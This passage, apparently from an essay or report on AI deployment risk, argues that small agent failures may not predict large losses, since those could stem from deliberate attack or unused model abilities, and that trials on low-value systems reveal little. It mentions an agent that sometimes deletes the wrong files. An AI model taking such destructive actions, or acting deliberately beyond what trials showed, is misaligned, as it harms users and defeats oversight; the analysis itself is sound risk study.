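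The calculation also assumes that small failures give warning of large ones. That is reasonable if both have the same cause, such as an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files, but less so if the largest losses would come from a deliberate attack or from an ability the model has had no reason to use. Developers can make a large first loss less likely by giving a model access only to low-value systems in the early stages, but the trial then provides little evidence about what will happen when customers connect the model to valuable ones.
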